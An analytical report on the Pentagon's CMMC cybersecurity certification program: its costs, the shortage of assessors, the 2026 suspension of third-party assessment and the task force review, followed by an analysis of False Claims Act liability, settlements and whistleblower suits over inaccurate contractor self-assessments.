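The Pentagon's estimates cover the cost of assessments but not of the 110 safeguards, which contractors handling CUI already had to put in place. A company that had complied with its contract would have paid for multifactor authentication, for example, years before it needed a certificate. If the Pentagon had counted such costs again, CMMC would have looked most expensive for the companies that had ignored their contracts.

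This is the right way to judge what certification adds, but it does not show what a contractor will have to pay. A machine shop that misunderstood the rules may have to buy new software, hire a consultant and pay an assessor in the same year. The total matters more to the owner than which of these costs CMMC created. Some companies may give up defense work as a result, which GAO lists as a risk to the program.

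On Holland & Knight's figures, the suspension lets a small business that starts with missing safeguards put off only about $105,000 of its $253,000 bill, or roughly two-fifths. The business must still pay the rest. To cut that larger share, the Pentagon would have to reduce the number of companies that hold CUI, pay for some of their safeguards, or require fewer safeguards.

The Pentagon and the National Security Agency (NSA) give contractors some free help. The Pentagon's Project Spectrum, which offers advice and training, had 21,535 registered companies in July 2025. The NSA's automated penetration testing had just over 500 participants that August. These services can reduce the cost of preparing for an assessment, but a company still has to secure its own network.

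### How FedRAMP adds to the cost

If CMMC required yearly assessments, as FedRAMP does, demand would triple to about 80,000 assessments a year. Unlike CMMC assessors, FedRAMP assessors do not need a government background investigation for Low and Moderate assessments.

CMMC also costs more because cloud providers that hold contractors' CUI must match the FedRAMP Moderate standard. The Cyber AB calls Microsoft's GCC High "extremely expensive" and pays separately for the supporting cloud services.

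A small contractor must first work out whether its IT provider counts as a cloud service, and then whether the provider's FedRAMP status is valid. The Cyber AB says FedRAMP's overlapping versions, including the new 20x route, have made this harder. If the provider has no valid status, the contractor must examine a large body of evidence to decide whether the service is equivalent to the FedRAMP Moderate standard. The Cyber AB suggests accepting other independent audits instead. This would give contractors more providers to choose from, but those audits may not cover everything in the standard.

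### Ways to reduce the cost or the number of assessments

Shared secure environments would reduce both the cost of certification and the shortage of assessors. Under the acquisition rule, a subcontractor that keeps no federal contract information or controlled unclassified information on its own systems does not need a CMMC assessment. If a machine shop could work on drawings inside its prime contractor's system, it might avoid certification.

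The Pentagon has been testing a secure cloud for small companies, which had 75 participants in July 2025, and the Army has been developing a marketplace of similar services. However, an intruder who broke into a shared system could steal many companies' drawings at once. A shop that prints drawings or loads them onto its milling machine would still have its own CUI to protect.

Smaller assessment teams would let the existing assessors staff more assessments at once, but without a second opinion during each one. If every assessment had used the one-person teams that The Cyber AB proposed for simple networks, the assessors available in June 2026 could have formed nearly 600 teams instead of about 405. The Cyber AB also wants commercial background checks to replace the government's. It points out that assessors rarely see CUI, while contractors' own employees handle it every day without the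 government check.

Automation could save assessors time by checking settings that a computer can read, such as whether every account requires a second factor to log in. The Cyber AB says the CMMC rule mostly requires manual work, although the latest international standard for inspection bodies permits some use of AI if people make the final decisions. But software cannot check whether staff escort visitors, and it can test only the systems that the contractor connects to it. PreVeil sells AI software that writes compliance documents for $3,500 a year, and if any company can cheaply produce a convincing security plan, assessors will learn less from reading one.

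Certifying fewer companies would ease the shortage of assessors. Certifying only the 8,350 medium and large companies would take about 2,800 assessments a year, well within the capacity available in June 2026. PreVeil proposes a similar approach, in which small companies would assess themselves using evidence that the government could audit. But a small machine shop may hold the same drawings as its prime contractor, and an intruder would probably choose the easier target.

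Random sampling would avoid this gap. Assessors could check 5 percent of the 80,000 companies each year, or about 4,000, and every company would know it might be next. However, the Pentagon would no longer know before awarding a contract that the contractor was secure, and each company would be assessed only once every 20 years on average. Sampling would therefore need severe penalties for false reports.

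A longer phase-in would give C3PAOs time to hire, but CUI would remain on unchecked networks in the meantime. Delay can also reduce the supply of assessors. The Cyber AB warned in August that C3PAOs and their staff would not survive another long pause unless companies could keep earning certificates that retained their value.

Demand for certification has continued so far. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* (2026) describes a survey by Redspin, whose vice president is a lead assessor. In the survey, 78 percent of contractors were still working toward certification or already had it, while 20 percent had paused their spending on it. Only 23 percent of prime contractors were relaxing their requirements for subcontractors, and 40 percent had not decided. If the undecided primes drop their requirements, assessors may leave for other work, and the Pentagon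 could face a shortage when it wants them back.

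## How CMMC went from certification for all to self-assessment

The Pentagon has changed its mind several times about which contractors need an outside assessor. In 2020, it planned to require one for all of them. The original version of CMMC had five levels, and a company would have needed a certificate from a C3PAO even at the lowest, where it might hold nothing more sensitive than a delivery schedule. The Pentagon no longer wanted to rely on contractors' own assurances, because the Inspector General had found in 2019 that contractors promised to protect CUI and then left gaps. But the auditors had tested only companies with CUI, so their findings did not cover the larger number of firms that held only FCI.

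### Five levels become three

In November 2021 the Pentagon cut CMMC's five levels to three and let companies at the lowest level assess themselves. GAO attributes the change to concerns about the first framework's complexity.

The Pentagon also expected at first that only about half the companies holding CUI would need an outside assessment, because it did not consider the other half's information especially risky, according to PubKGroup's *All CUI-Handling DoD Contractors Will Need Assessments Under CMMC 2.0*. David McKeown, the Pentagon's deputy chief information officer, later said that after further analysis "pretty much everybody" with CUI would need one. The test the Pentagon eventually adopted had much the same result, because almost any supplier of military equipment holds defense-related CUI.

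The table shows roughly how many companies each decision affected. It uses PubKGroup's figure of 140,000 contractors that handle only FCI, and PreVeil's estimate that 80,000 companies would need a Level 2 assessment.

| Decision | Who would need an outside assessor | Approximate number of companies |
|---|---|---|
| First version, 2020 | Every contractor with FCI or CUI | 220,000 |
| Revision of November 2021 | About half of those with CUI | 40,000 |
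| Later expectation, followed in the 2024 rule | Nearly all of those with CUI | 80,000 |
| Suspension of July 2026 | Nobody, under the Pentagon's own contracts | 0 |

McKeown's revision doubled the work that assessors would eventually have to do, although the number of levels stayed the same.

### The wait for the rules

The Pentagon needed one set of regulations to set up the revised program and another to put it into contracts. CMMC was largely on hold from 2022 through much of 2024 while officials worked on them, according to HSToday's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II, Launches 60-Day Review*. The Pentagon proposed the program rule in December 2023. The final version, published on October 15, 2024, took effect that December. The final contracting rule appeared in the Federal Register (2025) on September 10, after 97 respondents had commented on the proposal.

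The first phase therefore began almost six years after the Pentagon announced CMMC. Each phase was to add more outside checking:

- Phase 1, from November 10, 2025, relied mainly on self-assessment at Levels 1 and 2.
- Phase 2, from November 10, 2026, would have made a C3PAO certificate a regular condition of award for work with defense-related CUI.
- Phase 3, from November 2027, would have brought in DIBCAC's assessments at Level 3.
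- Phase 4, a year later, would have applied CMMC in full.

### The suspension of July 13, 2026

Eight months into Phase 1, the Pentagon issued two memoranda, which the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) describes. In the first, "Removing Barriers to Defense Industrial Base Expansion", chief information officer Kirsten Davies suspended Phase 2 and set up a task force to review the whole program within 60 days. The second, from the office of Michael Duffey, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, told contracting officers how to carry out the suspension.

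Davies blamed the cost of compliance and the lack of assessors. Ramish and Prince (2026) report in *DOD's Cyber Certification Pause May Heighten FCA Risks* that she also objected more broadly in her memo, calling CMMC "structurally incompatible" with the need to expand the defense industry rapidly. Even a cheap certificate would take time to get, and a start-up that had never worked for the Pentagon would need one before winning its first contract involving weapon drawings. Duffey likewise complained that cybersecurity rules were locking out start-ups and nontraditional manufacturers.

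The Pentagon also cited a Small Business Administration report that CMMC had driven some companies out of defense work and thereby delayed deliveries. According to *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, an analysis by the think tank CSIS, the effect on small businesses was the main reason for the pause. The evidence of lost suppliers is hard to interpret because certification was not yet a regular condition of contract award in July 2026. Many of the companies that had already left were probably reacting to costs they expected, demands from prime contractors, or the 110 safeguards themselves, which remain in force.

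Congress had been considering a different remedy, a $50 million grant program to help small and nontraditional contractors pay for assessments. It was a proposed provision in the annual defense bill, according to *DoD CMMC Phase II*, by the law firm Pillsbury. At the Pentagon's estimate of $104,670 to $117,768 per assessment, the program could have covered the full cost for between 420 and 480 companies. That would have helped some of the firms in the first year of Phase 2, but only a tiny fraction of the 80,000. Holland & Knight warned that the suspension could lead Congress to drop the grants.

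### What stopped and what continued

The announcement named only Phase 2, but the Pentagon also suspended Phases 3 and 4, as reported in Defense One's *Pentagon halts Phase 2 of cybersecurity certification program, launches 60-day ‘reform’ review*. Program offices could no longer require assessment by a C3PAO or DIBCAC. The Pentagon also stopped granting waivers exempting purchases from these assessments. Latham & Watkins' *What Defense Contractors Should Know About DOD Suspension of CMMC Phase 2* explains that the waivers were no longer needed.

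Before July, the Pentagon could still require a C3PAO assessment at its discretion under the Phase 1 rules, according to Holland & Knight's advice to its clients. The Department of War, which is the better authority, now states on its CMMC page that the program "may only require self-assessments".

Contractors whose contracts already required certification had to keep meeting that requirement until a contracting officer modified the contract. Holland & Knight expected the timing to vary between contracting offices. Two machine shops doing similar work could therefore have had different obligations for several months.

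The rest of Phase 1 continued, including the scores and the annual affirmations. Davies said the government could still inspect a contractor in person or review its documents at any time. The Pentagon also offered contractors a list of ten priorities for office computers and factory machinery, called "Brilliant at the Basics". McGuireWoods' *DoW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements, Launches 60-Day Review* (2026) describes the list as a practical benchmark for the interim. A small firm can act on ten priorities more easily than on 110 requirements, but a firm that follows only the ten may still breach its contract.

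The Pentagon again lets contractors judge their own compliance, as it did before CMMC, but the standard is higher. In 2020 a contractor could report a score of 40 and still win work. Under Phase 1, a contractor bidding for work that requires Level 2 needs a score of at least 88, and a senior company official must affirm the result.

### The memo of September 3

In September the Pentagon gave the pause a firmer legal basis. A new acquisition memo directed contracting officers to remove third-party assessment requirements and keep the Phase 1 self-assessments, MeriTalk reported. The instruction was much like July's, but without the memo, contracting officers might have felt bound by the published rules, which still had Phase 2 starting on November 10.

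The Pentagon formalized the pause eight days before the task force was due to finish its review on September 11. Officials may only have wanted to avoid confusion in November, but under the memo, certification would stay suspended unless the Pentagon made a new decision to bring it back.

### What the task force heard

Davies said the task force included leaders from the Pentagon's acquisition, intelligence and legal offices, and from the Small Business Administration and the White House. She would not name the members or say how many there were, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon task force to review CMMC hits the ground running*. The group reported to her principal deputy, and one of its member agencies had supplied the research she cited for the suspension, so it was poorly placed to decide whether she had been wrong to suspend certification.

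The task force did collect evidence from a much wider group. By the August 14 deadline, the Pentagon had received more than 1,100 responses to its request for comments, over 10,000 pages in total. More than 3,000 people attended its meetings around the country. One of the Pentagon's seven questions, published on the same day that it made self-assessment its main check, was whether self-assessments improve cybersecurity in practice.

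Davies told a conference on September 9 that more than half of the respondents favored "putting this on hold and seeking some level of reform", Harper reported. She said that some had asked why the program existed. Her figure is weak evidence of how many wanted self-assessment to be permanent, because a respondent could support the pause and still want outside checks. For example, Redspin, which sells CMMC assessments, commended the decision in its *Reforming CMMC RFI* and agreed that the existing model could not serve more than 100,000 companies. It also asked the Pentagon to keep independent verification and to judge whether safeguards work rather than how well a company documents them.

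Other responses were similarly mixed. In *CMMC RFI Response* (2026), Schellman, another assessment firm, wanted to keep the program but remove duplicate evidence and what it called the "all-or-nothing cliff", where a company can lose its certificate over a problem such as half-finished multifactor login. EDUCAUSE, an association for information technology in higher education, asked for more flexible requirements and better access to the Pentagon's compliance experts, according to Cummings's *EDUCAUSE Responds to CMMC Program Review* (2026). The Pentagon could grant both requests without changing who does the assessment.

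### What the task force concluded

Davies had promised to publish the task force's report after taking about 15 days to compile the recommendations, which suggested publication in late September. She said the outcome could range from small adjustments to an overhaul. On October 27, Federal News Network reported that the task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps to address the program's long-standing problems.

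Three weeks later, Lyndon Lattie described to Congress a conclusion about the value of clearer CUI marking. It is consistent with what Davies's office had already said about the comments it received. Officials can also act on it quickly, since they can mark their own documents properly without rewriting the CMMC rule.

The hearing took place on November 18, eight days after Phase 2 would have begun. The pause was still in place, and witnesses were still proposing changes to the program. Representative Gil Cisneros, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, urged the Pentagon to use the review to focus on the risks that warrant protection and to make the safeguards affordable for small firms.

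### Robots or compliance

Davies and Duffey visited Kform, a small defense manufacturer in Virginia, in the week of the suspension. Callye Keen, who runs it, told them that every year he has to choose between complying with CMMC and buying another piece of equipment, investing in a robot or hiring an engineer. According to GovCIO Media's *Where the Pentagon’s CMMC Overhaul Could Go Next*, Duffey said that Level 2 compliance costs about $150,000 on average, which companies could spend on manufacturing and actual security.

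The suspension frees only the part of that money that would have paid for the assessment. Not all small firms wanted weaker requirements. Lattie told Congress that the threat was real and the answer was "not to lower the bar". He wanted the Pentagon to apply the requirements to the information that matters.

### How will contractors prove compliance?

Assessors asked Davies how anyone would now show that contractors were following federal policy. She told the September conference that the Pentagon still had to resolve this. Two months after suspending outside certification, the Pentagon had no replacement beyond self-assessment and a limited number of government inspections.

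Jacob Hill of Summit 7 argued that the Pentagon was giving up a tool it could use on a large scale, whereas DIBCAC has few auditors. He said DIBCAC had found companies whose true scores were 100 or 150 points below what they had reported. Like the MORSECORP case, these examples cannot show how common such errors are.

Companies that had already earned certificates have a different complaint. About 2,000 had paid for an outside assessment, and competitors can now bid for the same contracts with scores they gave themselves. Matthew Travis, who heads The Cyber AB, pointed to the "immense investment" companies had made in the program. Holland & Knight notes that anyone buying a defense company now has less independent evidence of its security, so a certificate may still help the seller. The firm also cites industry reports that CMMC assessors had been finding export-control violations the companies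 did not know about, a side benefit the government now loses.

The Cyber AB rejects the description of CMMC as bureaucracy, arguing that private firms do the assessments in a competitive market. It still supports cutting unnecessary costs, duplicate paperwork and inconsistent interpretations of the requirements.

Leslie Beavers, a former principal deputy chief information officer at the Pentagon, suggested a compromise in which companies would continue to assess themselves and be legally accountable for the result, and the government would scan the public-facing parts of their networks. She thought this might provide 80 or 90 percent of the confidence the Pentagon wants. A scan would be cheap and could cover every contractor, and it might catch a mail server with a known flaw. But it would not reveal that staff copy drawings to USB sticks, that nobody reads the logs, or that the owner's account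 needs only a password. Her estimate looks optimistic because so many of the standard's requirements concern what happens inside the company.

### What prime contractors ask for now

The best information on how companies reacted is still the Redspin survey from the summer of 2026. MeriTalk reported that 78.2 percent of respondents were continuing toward certification or already had it, while 21.9 percent had delayed certification or significantly slowed their work. Redspin benefits if contractors believe that their competitors are still pursuing certification. The 78.2 percent also overstates how many companies chose to continue, because it includes those that had finished before the suspension.

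Three-quarters of the respondents saw value in Level 2 certification apart from eligibility for contracts. Of these, 68.8 percent mentioned independent validation, and 58.3 percent mentioned better security. This is some evidence that companies want outside assessment even when the Pentagon does not require it. But companies that say they value a certificate may not pay for one, and a fifth of the respondents had paused their spending on certification.

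The effect of the pause on subcontractors depends largely on their prime contractors. About 37 percent of the primes in the survey were apparently keeping their requirements, while the rest were relaxing them or had not decided. Among subcontractors, 76.6 percent had heard nothing from their primes about the pause, and only 10.6 percent said a prime had paused its requirements. A machine shop that has heard nothing must either keep preparing for an assessment its customer may no longer want or stop and risk losing the work.

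### Was the middle tier too large?

Defense One wrote that the Pentagon had "essentially ended" CMMC, while McGuireWoods thought officials intended to reform it. Defense One is right about outside certification, at least for now, but the lowest tier has survived unchanged. In 2021 the Pentagon dropped its plan to require outside certification of companies with only FCI, before the requirement took effect in contracts. This part of the tiered design seems to have worked, in that it spared some 140,000 companies an expense that was hard to justify.

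The middle tier was the difficulty because it included nearly every holder of CUI, so C3PAOs would eventually have had to complete about 26,700 assessments a year. If the Pentagon had kept to its original 2021 plan of certifying half of these companies, they would have had to complete about 13,300. On the estimates given earlier, assessors could have managed about 15,500 a year by the fourth year of the rollout, even with half of them inactive, so the 2021 plan would have been demanding but feasible.

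The size of the tier does not fully explain the suspension. Davies said there were too few assessors for the November deadline, but the requirement would have applied to companies gradually, and there were probably enough assessors for the first two years. A smaller tier would not have lowered the bill for a machine shop still in it. Officials who mainly wanted to bring in new suppliers quickly might have suspended certification anyway.

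The suspension is hardest to defend at Level 3, which covers the information whose theft would do the most damage. Government inspectors do Level 3 assessments, so a shortage of private assessors is not a direct reason to stop them. Companies would first have needed a C3PAO certificate, but Level 3 is limited to those with the most critical CUI, and more than 110 C3PAOs were available. The Pentagon could have kept both checks for these companies and suspended certification for everyone else.

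The episode is therefore better evidence against how the Pentagon defined the middle tier than against having tiers. Clearer marking would remove companies that should never have been in that tier. But the supplier of a truck's seat bracket, whose drawings may be correctly marked, would stay in it unless program managers could also let such a company assess itself.

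## False Claims Act liability for inaccurate self-assessments

An outside assessor is unlikely to check a contractor's inflated score while the suspension lasts, but the contractor can still be sued under the False Claims Act, the federal law that penalizes knowingly false claims for government money. A wrong score breaks this law only if the contractor asked for payment, it knew the score was wrong or was reckless about whether it was accurate, and the falsehood mattered to the government's decision to pay.

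### From a wrong score to a false claim

Suppose the 30-person machine shop reports a score of 110 when its true score is 84. It wins a contract, delivers good parts for a year and sends 12 monthly invoices.

Each invoice is a claim, which the Act's text in the U.S. Code (2010) defines as a request for money that the government provides at least in part. The definition includes requests to a contractor that is spending the money on the government's behalf, so the Act covers the shop even if it is a subcontractor that bills only the prime contractor.

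Whether the invoices are false is less obvious, because the shop did deliver the parts. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Materiality Matters* (2016), the Supreme Court held unanimously in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016) that a claim can be false when a company makes specific statements about its goods or services but does not disclose that it broke an important requirement, and the omission makes those statements misleading. The shop might reply that an accurate description of a metal part does not mislead anyone about computer security. But the Act also penalizes a false statement that is material to a false claim, and the government could point to the score of 110 as such a statement.

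The government must then prove knowledge, but not that the shop intended to defraud anyone. The Act recognizes three kinds of knowledge. An owner who has a consultant's report giving a score of 84 but enters 110 has actual knowledge. An owner who suspects a problem and tells his staff not to look into it is deliberately ignorant. An owner who enters 110 without comparing the network with the requirements is probably acting in reckless disregard of the truth. An owner who studied the encryption requirement and misunderstood it has made an honest mistake, which the Act does not punish.

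The last element is materiality, which means that the falsehood could naturally influence the decision to pay. Manatt's *False Claims Act* reports that the Court called this standard "demanding" in *Escobar*. A requirement isn't material just because the government labeled it a condition of payment, according to FindLaw's summary of the decision, or because the government could legally have refused to pay. WilmerHale's *Supreme Court Upholds Implied Certification Liability, While Emphasizing Materiality Requirement* (2016) says courts should also look at what the government did in practice. If it consistently refused to pay companies that broke the requirement, the requirement was probably material, but if it paid in full while knowing about the violation, that is very strong evidence that the requirement was not material.

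This gives contractors a possible defense for the years before CMMC. The Pentagon awarded contracts to companies that reported low scores, so a contractor could argue that its gaps would have made no difference. The argument is weaker for a company that hid its gaps, because the Pentagon did not know about them when it paid. It is even weaker under CMMC, because a company with a score of 84 is ineligible for Level 2 work and a false score of 110 makes it look eligible. A company whose true score was 105, and whose remaining gaps were all deferrable, would have a better defense because it could have won the contract with its true score.

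### How the annual affirmation helps to prove knowledge

Investigators can ask the official who signed an affirmation what she checked before signing. She has to sign again every year, so a score that began as an honest mistake can become a knowing falsehood. If a consultant tells the shop in March that its score is 84, the official can't blame the original misunderstanding when she affirms full compliance in September.

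MORSECORP, the contractor that reported 104 when its true score was −142, was in a similar position before annual affirmations existed. A consultant told it the true score in July 2022, 18 months after it reported the wrong one. It did not correct the score until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it, according to the Justice Department's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*. Crowell & Moring's *For Better or MORSE* (2025) describes this as the first False Claims Act settlement based on a contractor's failure to update its score promptly after an outside assessment. If annual affirmations had been required, an official would probably have had to sign one while the company held the consultant's report.

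An inaccurate affirmation is weaker evidence of recklessness if the official who made it relied on a competent IT manager who had misread the standard.

### Damages, penalties and whistleblowers

A company that violates the Act owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. Since July 2025 the penalty has been between $14,308 and $28,619, according to Sidley Austin's *Department of Justice Announces 2025 Inflationary Adjustments to FCA Penalties* (2025). ArentFox Schiff's *Baseline, Not a Finish Line* (2026) gives the same range. Penalties for the machine shop's 12 invoices would therefore total between about $172,000 and $343,000, in addition to any damages.

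The damages are harder to predict. The government could argue that it paid for secure handling of its drawings and did not get it. The shop could answer that the parts worked and nobody stole anything. The shop would owe three times whatever loss the court found, so a $100,000 loss would add $300,000 to what it owed, and a finding of no loss would add nothing. Crowell & Moring's *Allegations of a Litany of Lyin’* (2024) notes that Penn State's settlement gave no figure for restitution, and suggests that the lack of a known breach may have made actual damages hard to show.

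Private whistleblowers can bring these cases on the government's behalf, in what are called qui tam suits. The Justice Department decides whether to take over each suit. If it succeeds, the whistleblower usually receives 15 to 30 percent of the money recovered. The Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025* reports 1,297 new whistleblower suits that year, compared with 401 investigations the government opened itself.

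Few False Claims Act cases concern computer security. In October 2021 the Justice Department started its Civil Cyber-Fraud Initiative, which uses the Act against those who knowingly supply deficient security products, misrepresent their security practices or fail to report incidents. Cybersecurity settlements came to more than $52 million in fiscal year 2025, according to Covington's *Justice Department Announces Record-Breaking False Claims Act Recoveries for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). That was triple the previous year's amount but less than 1 percent of all recoveries under the Act, most of which came from health care.

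### What contractors have settled

In a settlement, the defendant pays to end the case without a finding of liability, and usually no court decides whether the allegations were true. MORSECORP is a partial exception because it admitted the facts of its case, including the reported score and the consultant's warning. According to The Record, an auditor found that the company failed 78 percent of the requirements.

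The government alleged that Georgia Tech submitted a campus-wide score of 98 when it had no campus-wide system, and that the score was based on a "fictitious" environment. According to the Justice Department's *Georgia Tech Research Corporation Agrees to Pay $875,000*, a laboratory doing sensitive cyber-defense research also had no antivirus software until December 2021.

Penn State disclosed cybersecurity gaps in its scores, but the government alleged that it had misrepresented when it would fix them and had not pursued its plans to do so. The Justice Department's *The Pennsylvania State University Agrees to Pay $1.25M* says the case involved 15 contracts or subcontracts. A contractor can thus face False Claims Act allegations over a false completion date even if its score is honest.

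Other cases mainly concerned safeguards or documents that the contractor lacked. Raytheon allegedly had no system security plan for an internal development system that it used on 29 contracts and subcontracts, according to the Justice Department's *Raytheon Companies and Nightwing Group to Pay $8.4M*. Nightwing acquired part of the business in 2024, after the alleged conduct, but still joined the settlement. A company that buys a defense contractor may therefore have to deal with the contractor's past security failures.

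In the ILC Dover case, the government alleged missing plans and safeguards, deficient reporting and the use of an unsuitable cloud provider. It also alleged that consultants had warned the company in 2018 and 2024 that it lacked dozens of required controls. The Legal 500 reports that these findings would have produced scores of −59 and 21. One of the two companies allegedly failed to submit a current score. Neither company admitted liability.

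Aerojet Rocketdyne, which makes propulsion systems for missiles and launch vehicles, allegedly misrepresented its compliance with cybersecurity requirements in several contracts. It settled on the second day of trial, according to the Justice Department's *Aerojet Rocketdyne Agrees to Pay $9 Million*.

All six cases began with someone who had worked inside the organization.

| Contractor | Year announced | Settlement | Who sued | Whistleblower's share |
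|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aerojet Rocketdyne | 2022 | $9 million | A former employee | $2.61 million (29%) |
| Penn State | 2024 | $1.25 million | The former chief information officer of a research laboratory | $250,000 (20%) |
| MORSECORP | 2025 | $4.6 million | The head of security | $851,000 (19%) |
| Raytheon and Nightwing | 2025 | $8.4 million | A former director of engineering | $1.512 million (18%) |
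| Georgia Tech | 2025 | $875,000 | Two former members of the cybersecurity team | $201,250 (23%) |
| ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace | 2026 | $13 million | The former director of cybersecurity | $2.35 million (18%) |

Foley & Lardner's *Latest FCA Cybersecurity Settlement Shows Enforcement Remains a Priority Under Trump Administration* is the source for the MORSECORP whistleblower's position. Aerojet's whistleblower probably received a larger percentage because he litigated the case himself, and the Act allows a higher share when the government does not take over the case.

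The settlement amounts have little to do with how inaccurate the reported scores were. Georgia Tech paid less than a fifth of what MORSECORP did, although the government accused Georgia Tech of inventing the network it had scored. Report on Research Compliance's *GA Tech ‘Worked Hard to Educate’ DOJ* (2025) called the amount "surprisingly small".

The government also pursues small suppliers. Swiss Automation, an Illinois machining company, allegedly failed to protect drawings of parts it made for prime contractors, according to the Justice Department's *Illinois Precision Machining Company Agrees to Pay $421,234*. Its situation is very close to the machine shop's. In June 2026 the logistics contractor LOGZONE agreed to pay $507,144 to settle allegations concerning two Navy contracts between May 2021 and March 2025, according to Alston & Bird. Sidley Austin's *DOJ Reaches $507,144 Settlement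 with Defense Contractor* (2026) describes the case as a sign of closer scrutiny of self-assessments.

The Civil Cyber-Fraud Initiative also applies outside defense. Health Law Advisor's *DOJ False Claims Act Priorities* (2025) describes a $9.8 million settlement with the biotechnology company Illumina, which allegedly sold federal agencies gene-sequencing systems with vulnerable software.

### A criminal case over FedRAMP statements

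False statements about security can also lead to prison. In December 2025 a grand jury indicted Danielle Hillmer, a former manager at a cloud provider, for wire fraud, major government fraud and obstruction of federal audits. The charging documents do not name the company, but Washington Technology's *US charges former Accenture employee with misleading feds on cloud platform’s security* (2025) identifies it as Accenture Federal Services. The most serious charge carries up to 20 years in prison, according to the Justice Department's *Senior Manager for Government Contractor Charged in Cybersecurity Fraud Scheme* (2025).

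The government alleges that Hillmer claimed her company's platform met the FedRAMP High standard although colleagues and an outside firm had warned her that it did not. The firm had found more than 100 controls and other requirements that the company had not properly put in place. The company's security plan allegedly described multifactor login, one of the disputed safeguards, as "fully implemented". Prosecutors also accuse Hillmer of telling others to hide the platform's true state from third-party assessors during tests and demonstrations.

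The case was still pending in 2026, when the court denied Hillmer's request for a more detailed list of the alleged false statements (*United States of America v. Danielle Hillmer*, U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, opinion). Hillmer is presumed innocent. If the allegations are true, they also show a limit of outside assessment, because the company obtained its authorization even though assessors were present.

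### Does a false score pay?

A contractor that cares only about money would report a false score if leaving out safeguards saved it more than the penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught.

These inputs are illustrative. The machine shop saves $150,000 by not putting missing safeguards in place, which is close to Holland & Knight's estimate of what doing so costs a small business in the first year. If the government catches the shop, the shop pays $420,000, about what Swiss Automation paid. The 2 percent chance of being caught is a guess.

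| Case | Savings | Chance of being caught | Penalty | Expected penalty | Expected gain from the false score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $150,000 | 2% | $420,000 | $8,400 | $141,600 |
| Safeguards cost half as much | $75,000 | 2% | $420,000 | $8,400 | $66,600 |
| Penalty is three times as high | $150,000 | 2% | $1,260,000 | $25,200 | $124,800 |
| Detection is 20 times as likely | $150,000 | 40% | $420,000 | $168,000 | −$18,000 |

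With a $420,000 penalty, submitting a false score is profitable unless the chance of being caught reaches about 36 percent. Delay weakens deterrence. If the shop pays five years later and could earn 7 percent a year in the meantime, the penalty is equivalent to about $300,000 paid at the start, and the chance of being caught must reach 50 percent to remove the profit.

Doubling the penalty and doubling the chance of being caught have the same effect in this calculation, but the chance can rise much further. On a $1 million contract, the shop could owe at most about $3.3 million for its 12 invoices, and only if a court treated the whole contract price as the government's loss. A penalty that large would deter the shop at a 4.5 percent chance of being caught. But a 30-person company might go bankrupt before paying it, and settlements with small companies have been far lower.

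Judging roughly from the settlements, a contractor that knowingly inflates its score may have only a small chance of having to settle. This section covers nine defense settlements over more than four years, including one in a case that the contractor reported itself. If one in ten of the roughly 80,000 contractors that would need a Level 2 assessment had knowingly inflated its score, nine settlements would be about one for every 900 offenders. There are probably other settlements, and some suits are still in progress, but even ten times as many settlements would put the chance at only about 1 percent.

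The calculation leaves out legal fees, the loss of future contracts and the fear of prosecution, all of which make a false score less attractive. It also leaves out that many owners would not lie even if lying were profitable. However, it omits the profit on a contract that the shop could not have won honestly, which may be larger than the savings.

### How well does the Act work as a backstop?

The Act often works too late to protect the information. Cases can take years to settle, and a foreign government that stole drawings at the start could use them in the meantime. Aerojet's whistleblower sued in 2015 and settled in 2022. In the Georgia Tech case, two employees sued in July 2022, and the government did not file its own complaint until August 2024, according to the settlement agreement published by the Justice Department. The parties settled almost five years after the university submitted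 its score. Swiss Automation's case began in 2022 and ended in December 2025, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *FCA Settlement Signals Increased Cybersecurity Focus* (2025).

The threat of a lawsuit may change behavior long before anyone pays. MORSECORP corrected its score within three months of the subpoena and almost two years before it settled. But the correction still came more than two years after it reported the wrong score.

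The reliance on insiders is a bigger problem for small companies. Members of a university's cybersecurity team may check the reported score against the network, but in a machine shop perhaps only the owner and one IT contractor know the real score. A whistleblower would get between $63,000 and $126,000 from a $420,000 settlement, which may not seem worth several years of litigation and possibly losing a career. But the Act makes employers liable for retaliation, and the Swiss Automation suit shows that someone may come forward even against a small supplier.

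Evidence has also come from the government and from consultants. DIBCAC helped with the Penn State investigation, and its parent agency helped with LOGZONE. Consultants' findings were important in the MORSECORP and ILC Dover cases. But the companies hired these consultants, and a contractor that hires none has less evidence against it in its files. A contractor can't safely stay ignorant on purpose, because the Act treats deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but investigators may find it hard to tell deliberate ignorance from ordinary thrift.

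The Act also applies only to false claims for government money. It covers a subcontractor that never deals directly with the Pentagon, but not a company that takes no federal money, however much harm its product could do. The Act doesn't punish honest errors, which is fair to the companies but leaves their drawings exposed.

### Does the threat of a lawsuit discourage candor?

An honest low score is not a false statement, so the Act should encourage a company to report one. But a company that discovers its earlier score was too high may be reluctant to correct it. If the machine shop corrects its 110 to 84, it may lose its eligibility for new work and draw attention to the invoices it has already sent, so its owner may prefer to fix the gaps quietly.

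Under the False Claims Act, a court can reduce triple damages to double if a company tells the government everything it knows about a violation within 30 days of learning of it, and before any case has begun or the company knows of an investigation. The company must also cooperate fully. If the government's loss were $100,000, the reduction would lower damages from $300,000 to $200,000. On damages alone, the company would expect to save money by disclosing only if it thought its chance of otherwise being caught was more than two-thirds.

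Prosecutors can offer better settlement terms to contractors that disclose violations voluntarily. Aero Turbine, a California defense contractor, and its private equity owner did so and received credit for cooperating, according to the Justice Department's *California Defense Contractor and Private Equity Firm Agree to Pay $1.75M*. They still paid $1.75 million, more than Penn State paid after a whistleblower's suit. The cases may have differed in seriousness, but a small contractor comparing the two amounts would see no obvious reward for coming forward. A published discount for contractors that promptly correct their scores would make the benefit easier to predict.

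### The constitutional challenge to whistleblower suits

Insiders have started so many of these cases that the Act would be much weaker if courts stopped private people from suing on the government's behalf. In 2024 a federal district court in Florida ruled in *Zafirov*, a case unrelated to cybersecurity, that the whistleblower provisions violated the Constitution's Appointments Clause, which governs the appointment of federal officers.

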